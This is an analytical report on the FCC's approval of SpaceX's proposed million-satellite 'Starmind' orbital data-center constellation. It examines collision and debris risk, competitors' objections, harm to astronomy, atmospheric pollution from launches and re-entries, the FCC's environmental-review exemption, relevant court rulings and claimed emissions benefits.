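SpaceX expects to do much better. The FCC lets operators count the risk of a large collision as zero while a satellite can steer away, so the first limit mainly concerns satellites that have failed. In March, SpaceX said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience (a satellite-year is one satellite operating for one year).

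This is an impressive record, but it is weaker evidence about Starmind's upper shells than SpaceX implied. The figure includes only dead satellites that are still in orbit, and Starlink flies low enough that drag has already removed many of its failed satellites. At the same failure rate near 1,000 km, nearly all the failed satellites would still be in orbit.

Suppose SpaceX kept 500,000 satellites in its two highest shells, as in the March layout, and replaced them every five years. If 99% of disposals succeeded, which would meet the FCC's goal for large constellations, disposal would still fail for 5,000 satellites in each five-year period. After 30 years there would be about 30,000 dead satellites in or near those shells, almost three times the size of Starlink today.

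A limit on the whole constellation would deal with this more directly. In 2020, the FCC asked for comments on limiting a system's total probability of collisions with large objects, and on requiring a bond that an operator would lose if it failed to dispose of its satellites. But on the form that SpaceX completed for Starmind, the FCC still asked for the probability for each satellite.

### Amazon's and Viasat's objections

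Amazon and Viasat told the FCC that Starmind would make collisions more likely. SpaceX replied that its competitors had assumed unrealistic orbits and failure rates. It also called Viasat's arguments "exhausted, debunked tropes" and said Viasat had offered no new evidence.

The dispute centers on how often the satellites will fail. SpaceX is right that its record should count for more than a competitor's guess. But Starmind satellites would be much larger than Starlink satellites, carry different equipment and mostly fly higher, so SpaceX can't assume they will fail as rarely. SpaceX told the FCC it would finish detailed studies of collisions involving dead satellites after settling the design and altitudes, so the FCC was right not to accept the plan for the upper shells yet.

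#### How much space would Starmind take up?

Amazon argued that the constellation would fill a large part of low orbit. SpaceX answered that the satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this figure by adding up the volumes of one-kilometre-wide tubes drawn around each orbital plane.

The arithmetic is correct for the 1,544 planes in the March layout, but the volume of the tubes is a poor measure of risk because planes cross one another and dead satellites don't stay inside their tubes. By altitude, the layout covers about 114 km of the 1,500 km range, or 7.6%. Other operators could use those altitudes too, but they would have to coordinate with a very large number of satellites.

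The crossings would also be fast, at roughly 8–13 km per second where the 30-degree and near-polar shells overlap. Neighbours in one near-polar plane would travel in the same direction at almost the same speed. A failed satellite could soon drift across the 4 km to the next one, but SpaceX would normally have more time to respond than at a crossing.

#### Could rockets still get through?

Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd, saying that launching more than 10,000 Starlink satellites had not seriously restricted launch times and that it had moved satellites to make way for Amazon's rockets.

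The satellites would be less densely packed than the image of a wall suggests. In the lowest 30-degree shell of the March layout, each would have on average a volume of space equal to a cube 34 km on each side. But that is dense enough to affect launches. FAA rules let a launch company either keep its rocket 25 km from working satellites or show that the chance of hitting one is no more than 1 in 100,000. A rocket could hardly cross this shell while staying 25 km from every satellite, so the company would probably have to show that the collision risk is within the limit.

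That method requires accurate predictions of where the satellites will be. SpaceX publishes these predictions for Starlink about once an hour. This is a strong answer to Amazon as long as the satellites are under control. SpaceX also plans to use "frozen orbits", whose shape stays nearly constant, to create gaps that recur at predictable times.

Amazon has its own reason to object because its satellites fly at about 590–630 km. Every Starmind satellite bound for the upper shells would have to climb past them, and most would pass them again on the way down. SpaceX pointed out that Amazon had asked the FCC to keep second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 km. That request may show that Amazon wants to protect its orbits from a competitor, but Amazon's motive doesn't change how safe the additional traffic would be.

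### Concerns from NASA and other organizations

NASA asked for details of the orbits and launch schedule so it could work out when its own missions could launch. SpaceX agreed to share them and to coordinate with NASA under their existing agreements. SpaceX responded much more respectfully to NASA than to Amazon, although both raised some of the same problems.

One of these is the traffic past crewed space stations. SpaceX told the FCC that Starlink satellites usually spend one to three days on checks after launch, then 15–17 days climbing to their orbits above the International Space Station. If SpaceX launched 200,000 Starmind satellites a year to maintain a full constellation, and they climbed at that pace, about 9,000 would be on their way up at any time, and others would be coming down.

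The International Space Station will probably have retired before Starmind gets that large. China's station or new commercial ones could still be flying at similar altitudes, and their crews would depend on SpaceX to keep thousands of satellites clear of them.

NASA, DarkSky and the Secure World Foundation also raised concerns about disposal. Between them, they asked whether re-entry could work on this scale, how SpaceX would prevent collisions in high disposal orbits and whether ageing solar panels would shed debris. SpaceX promised to limit small debris and keep its satellites reliable, but gave few figures.

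The Secure World Foundation praised SpaceX's record on safety and openness but worried that a good record with thousands of satellites may not be enough for a million. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* quotes a separate passage in which the foundation called the recent applications for orbital data centers "a qualitative shift in the scale" of constellations.

The AAS also filed a petition to deny. The Starmind order records that the AAS, Amazon and Viasat opposed the application on grounds that included debris, collisions and astronomy.

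The FCC denied all three petitions, according to Canales. Its caution about the upper shells still gave the opponents part of what they wanted. It is unconfirmed how the FCC responded to their individual calculations, or whether it assessed the risk from the constellation as a whole.

### What research suggests about crowded orbits

Two studies from 2025 help explain the risks, though neither modelled Starmind. *An Orbital House of Cards*, by Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, estimated that if satellites suddenly lost the ability to avoid one another, a collision would be likely within days, compared with months in 2018, before companies began launching large constellations.

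This shows how much safety now depends on constant control. It doesn't mean that a collision is due within days, because satellites normally avoid one another. A large Starmind would increase the dependence on control, since the number of pairs of satellites that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number in orbit. Ten times as many satellites in the same space would make about 100 times as many such pairs.

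Parker, Brown and Linares studied the longer term in *Greenhouse gases reduce the satellite carrying capacity of low Earth orbit*. Carbon dioxide warms the air near the ground but cools the upper atmosphere, which then shrinks. Satellites and debris meet less drag, so they stay in orbit longer. If emissions are high, the number of satellites that can safely orbit between 200 and 1,000 km might fall by half to two-thirds between 2000 and 2100.

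Starmind's authorized shells are almost entirely in that range. Even in today's atmosphere, a dead satellite at 1,000 km would stay in orbit for centuries after the licence expires, so SpaceX's final debris plan will need to account for a future atmosphere that removes debris more slowly.

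## How did the FCC answer environmental and astronomy objections?

The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review of Starmind and denied the American Astronomical Society's petition. It dismissed environmental concerns and effects on optical astronomy as outside its authority, so it did not decide how much harm a million satellites might do.

### How bright would the satellites be?

The American Astronomical Society said that Starmind's satellites would be "larger (and therefore brighter) and more numerous" and would stay visible for longer at night, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The society warned that they would undermine decades of federal investment in observatories. The International Astronomical Union, the Royal Astronomical Society and the European Southern Observatory also raised concerns with the FCC. Other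 commenters worried about wildlife and people's sleep.

Satellites are visible after dark while they are still in sunlight. In the tropics, a satellite directly overhead at 550 km goes dark about an hour and a half after sunset, and one at 1,000 km goes dark after about two hours. Most Starmind satellites would fly higher than Starlink's, so the AAS is right that they would stay visible for longer.

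If SpaceX built the layout it described in March, an average of about 58,000 satellites would be above an observer's horizon at any moment. Many would be low in the sky or in Earth's shadow. A person in a dark place can see only about 4,500 stars at once, so the satellites' brightness would help determine whether visible satellites outnumbered visible stars.

SpaceX told the FCC that it aims to keep working satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which it described as barely visible even in the darkest skies. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and a difference of five is a factor of 100 in brightness. A magnitude 7 satellite still leaves a streak across a telescope's image, but astronomers can correct more of the damage than they can with a brighter satellite.

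For Starmind's upper shells, this goal is weaker than the limit astronomers recommend. A 2020 workshop that the AAS helped organize set the limit at magnitude 7 for satellites at 550 km, and at 7 + 2.5 × log₁₀(altitude ÷ 550 km) above that. Higher satellites need to be fainter because they cross an image more slowly. At 1,000 km, the limit is about magnitude 7.65.

SpaceX has struggled to make smaller satellites faint enough. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness* (Mallama and Cole, 2025) found that several constellations, including Starlink, had satellites brighter than astronomers recommend. A Starmind satellite that reflected ten times as much light as a Starlink satellite would be 2.5 magnitudes brighter.

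The dawn-dusk orbits could make satellites appear dimmer. A satellite there can face its solar panels towards the Sun while keeping them nearly edge-on to the ground, so observers on the night side would mostly see the unlit backs. Satellites in the 30-degree shells would lack this advantage, because observers could see the sunlit side of their panels after dusk.

SpaceX's brightness goal does little for other kinds of astronomy:

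- **Space telescopes.** Borlaff, Marcum and Howell (2025), in *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy*, modelled 560,000 satellites. They estimated that satellite trails would cross about 40% of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and more than 96% of those from three other telescopes. Starmind alone could have almost twice that many satellites.
- **Infrared telescopes.** The satellites' radiators would give off heat as infrared light, which shading can't remove. SpaceX said that no widely accepted limits exist and promised to develop some with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many US observatories.
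- **Radio telescopes.** Even with Starmind's backup radios off, its electronics could leak radio noise. In 2024, Bassa and colleagues reported that this noise was up to 32 times as strong from second-generation Starlink satellites as from the first generation.

### Pollution from launches and re-entries

The AAS, DarkSky and others also objected to pollution of the upper atmosphere. In July, Earthjustice's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) drew on reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and from the national science academies of the G7 countries.

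When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminium can turn into tiny particles of aluminium oxide, or alumina. These may stay for years in the upper atmosphere, where they can affect temperatures and ozone. Maloney and colleagues (2025) modelled the release of 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year, an amount they thought re-entering satellites could reach by 2040. In their model, the alumina changed temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5°C and weakened winds around the South Pole.

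Starmind could exceed that amount by itself. If 60 satellites filled a Starship carrying 100 tonnes, each would weigh about 1.7 tonnes. Replacing 200,000 a year would bring more than 330,000 tonnes of old satellites into the atmosphere. If 3% of that weight became alumina, it would reach the amount in the study.

Launches pollute the upper atmosphere too. SpaceX cited a 2022 GAO finding that they reduced total ozone in the stratosphere by much less than 0.1%, but that finding was based on the number of launches at the time. Revell, Bannister and colleagues modelled about 2,000 launches a year in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025). In their model, ozone fell by about 0.3% worldwide and by almost 4% over Antarctica in spring.

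Maintaining a full Starmind could take about 3,300 Starship launches a year, but ozone loss would not simply rise in proportion to the number of launches. Starship burns methane and doesn't emit the chlorine that solid-fuel rockets do, but it is far larger than most rockets, and scientists know little about how much soot it leaves at high altitude.

SpaceX acknowledged that scientists do not fully understand what happens when satellites burn up, and promised to time some re-entries so that researchers could measure them. Combining these measurements with phased deployment is a sensible way to learn, but no known condition requires SpaceX to stop expanding if the measurements show harm.

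### Does the FCC lack authority, or is it exempt from review?

Whether the FCC has authority over these harms is a separate legal question from whether it is exempt from environmental review. Without authority, it can't restrict a satellite for being bright or polluting the air, however strong the evidence. An exemption would mean it doesn't have to study the harm before granting a licence, but it might still be able to act on what others have found.

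#### The limits of the FCC's authority

The FCC took a similar position in July 2026, when it approved Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite, Earendil-1. *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency said it had no authority to regulate satellites' light. Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* explains that the Space Bureau distinguished radio spectrum and debris, which it regulates, from what a satellite does with sunlight, which it does not.

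The Communications Act doesn't mention satellite brightness or re-entry pollution, and FCC staff are not experts in either. The Act also doesn't mention orbital debris, but the FCC regulates it under its broad duty to serve the public interest. The agency can argue that debris is more closely connected to radio, since a collision can end a satellite's communications.

The FCC was less consistent in weighing Starmind's benefits and harms. It counted American leadership in artificial intelligence as a reason to approve the constellation, although that has little to do with radio. If the public interest is broad enough to include this benefit, the FCC needs a good explanation for leaving out pollution and damage to astronomy.

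Its own five-year disposal rule makes re-entry pollution especially hard to dismiss, because some of that pollution results directly from complying with the rule.

#### The case against a review

NEPA, the environmental review law, requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions but not to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that an agency need not study effects it has no power to prevent, so the limits of the FCC's authority affect what it must study.

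SpaceX gave two other reasons to skip a review. It argued that NEPA doesn't apply to satellites in space, because Congress excluded actions whose effects are "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". It also argued that Starmind would qualify for a categorical exclusion even if NEPA did apply.

A categorical exclusion covers a type of decision that an agency has already found to have no significant environmental effect. The FCC has used one for satellite licences since 1986. To get a closer review, opponents must show both that a project may have a significant effect and that extraordinary circumstances justify the review.

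In its March filing, SpaceX listed four environmental objections that the FCC had rejected for Starlink. Starmind's size makes some of the FCC's answers less convincing.

| Objection | The FCC's answer for Starlink | What differs for Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected sunlight | SpaceX was working with astronomers to reduce it | The satellites would be larger and mostly higher |
| Metals from re-entry | Two European Space Agency studies found negligible effects compared with other human activities | A full constellation could mean 200,000 re-entries a year |
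| Collisions | The FCC already reviews debris plans | It has not yet received a final plan for the upper shells |
| Rocket launches | The FAA reviews their environmental effects | SpaceX would need thousands of launches a year |

In January 2026, the FCC said that Starlink's opponents had presented no new information on re-entry in three years. That would be a poor answer to the objections to Starmind, because the Maloney and Revell studies both appeared in 2025. It is unconfirmed whether anyone submitted them to the FCC in this case.

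The FCC also has reason to doubt that its 1986 conclusion applies to today's constellations. In 2022, the GAO recommended that the FCC re-examine whether large constellations should qualify for the exclusion.

Relying on the FAA leaves a gap because the agency usually studies launches from particular sites, and it licenses the return of spacecraft designed to survive re-entry, not the disposal of satellites that burn up. No agency is known to have studied the combined effect of Starmind's launches and re-entries.

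### The September 2026 exemption

On 30 September, eight weeks before the Starmind order, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

The vote went further than the categorical exclusion. Under the exclusion, NEPA still applied to satellite licences, and opponents could ask for a review by showing extraordinary circumstances. If NEPA doesn't apply at all, they lose that option. The FCC also effectively rejected Earthjustice's request for a joint review of all the orbital data center applications.

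The FCC's legal basis was probably the same territorial argument that SpaceX made. In 2025, the FCC had proposed excluding space operations from NEPA because their effects lie outside the United States, relying on a definition that Congress added to NEPA in 2023.

The difficulty is the word "entirely". SpaceX pointed out that no country can claim sovereignty over outer space, which supports the view that a satellite's orbit is outside US territory, but the satellite's effects may still reach US territory. Reflected sunlight reaches telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, and particles from re-entry can drift into the air above the United States. The FCC has a stronger case for operations that affect only other objects in orbit.

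People were still arguing about Starmind's effects shortly before the vote. On 22 September, the Center for Space Environmentalism (CSE) filed its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026), answering a letter from SpaceX to the FCC.

It is unconfirmed whether the Starmind order relies on the September decision, the older exclusion or both, and whether the new exemption had taken effect by 25 November. If the Bureau gave several independent reasons for skipping a review, a challenger would have to defeat all of them.

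The FCC considered whether it had to take environmental effects into account, but it didn't assess how large they might be. Canales writes that it set the environmental questions aside "unexamined". One critic quoted in Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) went further, saying the FCC had acted "without any thought to the impacts on Earth".

### What have the courts decided?

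SpaceX told the FCC that courts had "consistently rejected" these environmental arguments. That overstates what the D.C. Circuit decided in its two cases on Starlink.

#### Viasat, 2022

Viasat challenged the FCC's 2021 decision to let SpaceX move first-generation Starlink satellites to lower orbits, arguing that the agency should have carried out an environmental review.

The court found that Viasat lacked standing, meaning that it had not shown the kind of harm that would entitle it to sue, so the court did not decide whether Viasat was right. It considered the risk that a Starlink satellite would hit one of Viasat's too speculative. Viasat also said that Starlink would hurt it as a competitor, but that kind of harm does not count under NEPA, which protects the environment.

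Viasat might have a better argument about collisions with a million satellites. It would still have to show a real risk to its own satellites, which is harder while no Starmind satellites are in orbit.

#### International Dark-Sky Association, 2024

DarkSky brought this case under its former name to challenge the 2022 Starlink grant. Two of its members, one of them an astronomy professor, said the satellites would interfere with their view of the night sky. The court accepted that this gave the group standing, according to Courthouse News.

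DarkSky lost on the merits. Judge Neomi Rao (2024) wrote for the court that the FCC's order was "lawful and reasonably explained". The court accepted that SpaceX's efforts to make its satellites fainter were enough to avoid a significant effect. It also upheld the FCC's findings on re-entry and its reliance on the FAA for launches.

This is the more useful precedent for SpaceX, but it doesn't settle the Starmind case. The court upheld the FCC's judgment about 7,500 satellites on the evidence available in 2022. It did not have to decide whether NEPA applies to satellites in space or whether the same reasoning would hold for a constellation more than 100 times as large.

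A later Supreme Court ruling makes a NEPA challenge harder. In May 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Court told judges to give agencies wide discretion over the scope and detail of environmental reviews. The ruling would help the FCC defend a limited review, but it gives less support to a claim that NEPA doesn't apply at all, because judges must decide for themselves what Congress meant by "entirely outside" US jurisdiction.

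### Does Starmind have any astronomy conditions?

When the FCC approved second-generation Starlink in 2022, it required SpaceX to work with the NSF to reduce the satellites' effects on optical telescopes. In January 2023, SpaceX told the FCC that it had reached an agreement with the NSF.

It is unconfirmed whether the Starmind order contains a similar condition. A condition to protect optical astronomy seems unlikely because the FCC now says it has no authority over the subject. One protecting radio telescopes is more plausible because preventing radio interference is central to the FCC's work.

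Dropping the optical condition would also make it harder to rely on the DarkSky ruling, in which SpaceX's work with astronomers helped justify the lack of a review. The FCC could point to SpaceX's voluntary promises instead:

- SpaceX will consider brightness from the start of the design and test ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar panels or turn them away from observers.
- It has begun talks about Starmind with the NSF, NASA and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky.
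- It will continue working with the NSF and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory. Under an existing agreement, they share data in real time so that Starlink satellites can avoid transmitting towards telescopes during sensitive observations.

SpaceX says Starlink has caused no reported cases of harmful interference to radio astronomy under these arrangements. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about reflected light or heat from much larger satellites.

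The magnitude 7 target is also only a goal, and the FCC would have trouble enforcing it after saying that it has no authority over brightness. Astronomers will therefore depend on SpaceX being willing to change its design and possibly give up some computing power. They have the most influence now, before SpaceX starts mass production.

### Would orbital data centers be cleaner?

SpaceX argued that Starmind would reduce environmental harm overall by avoiding the electricity, water and land that data centers on the ground use. It said it had studied the subject extensively and called Starmind the most sustainable way to meet demand for AI, but its March filing gave no figures for the constellation's total emissions.

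The argument is fairly strong for carbon dioxide from rocket fuel, if SpaceX meets its targets. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which produces nearly 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. SpaceX hopes to get 100 kW of computing power from each tonne of satellite, so 100 tonnes of satellites running continuously for five years would use about 440 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The launch fuel would add about 7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with roughly 400 grams from a gas power plant.

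With a tenth as much computing power per tonne, the figure would rise to about 70 grams. Neither estimate includes making the satellites, producing the fuel or replacing satellites that fail early.

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs et al., 2025) tried to include more of these effects and estimated that computing in orbit could cause up to ten times the carbon emissions of computing on the ground, mainly because of launches and re-entries. Much of the difference from SpaceX's claim depends on how much computing capacity a rocket can carry, which SpaceX has yet to demonstrate with a working satellite.

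Starmind looks better environmentally when compared with a data center that runs on gas than with one that runs on solar or wind power. It would reduce pollution on the ground only if it replaced data centers there. If demand for AI keeps growing, companies may build both kinds, especially since Canales found that computing in orbit would cost more.

Carbon dioxide is also only one kind of pollution. Starmind would reduce some demand for water, land and electricity on the ground but add metal particles and soot to the upper atmosphere, where scientists have much less experience measuring the damage. If the FCC has no authority to consider those harms, it should not count SpaceX's claimed environmental benefits in Starmind's favor either.
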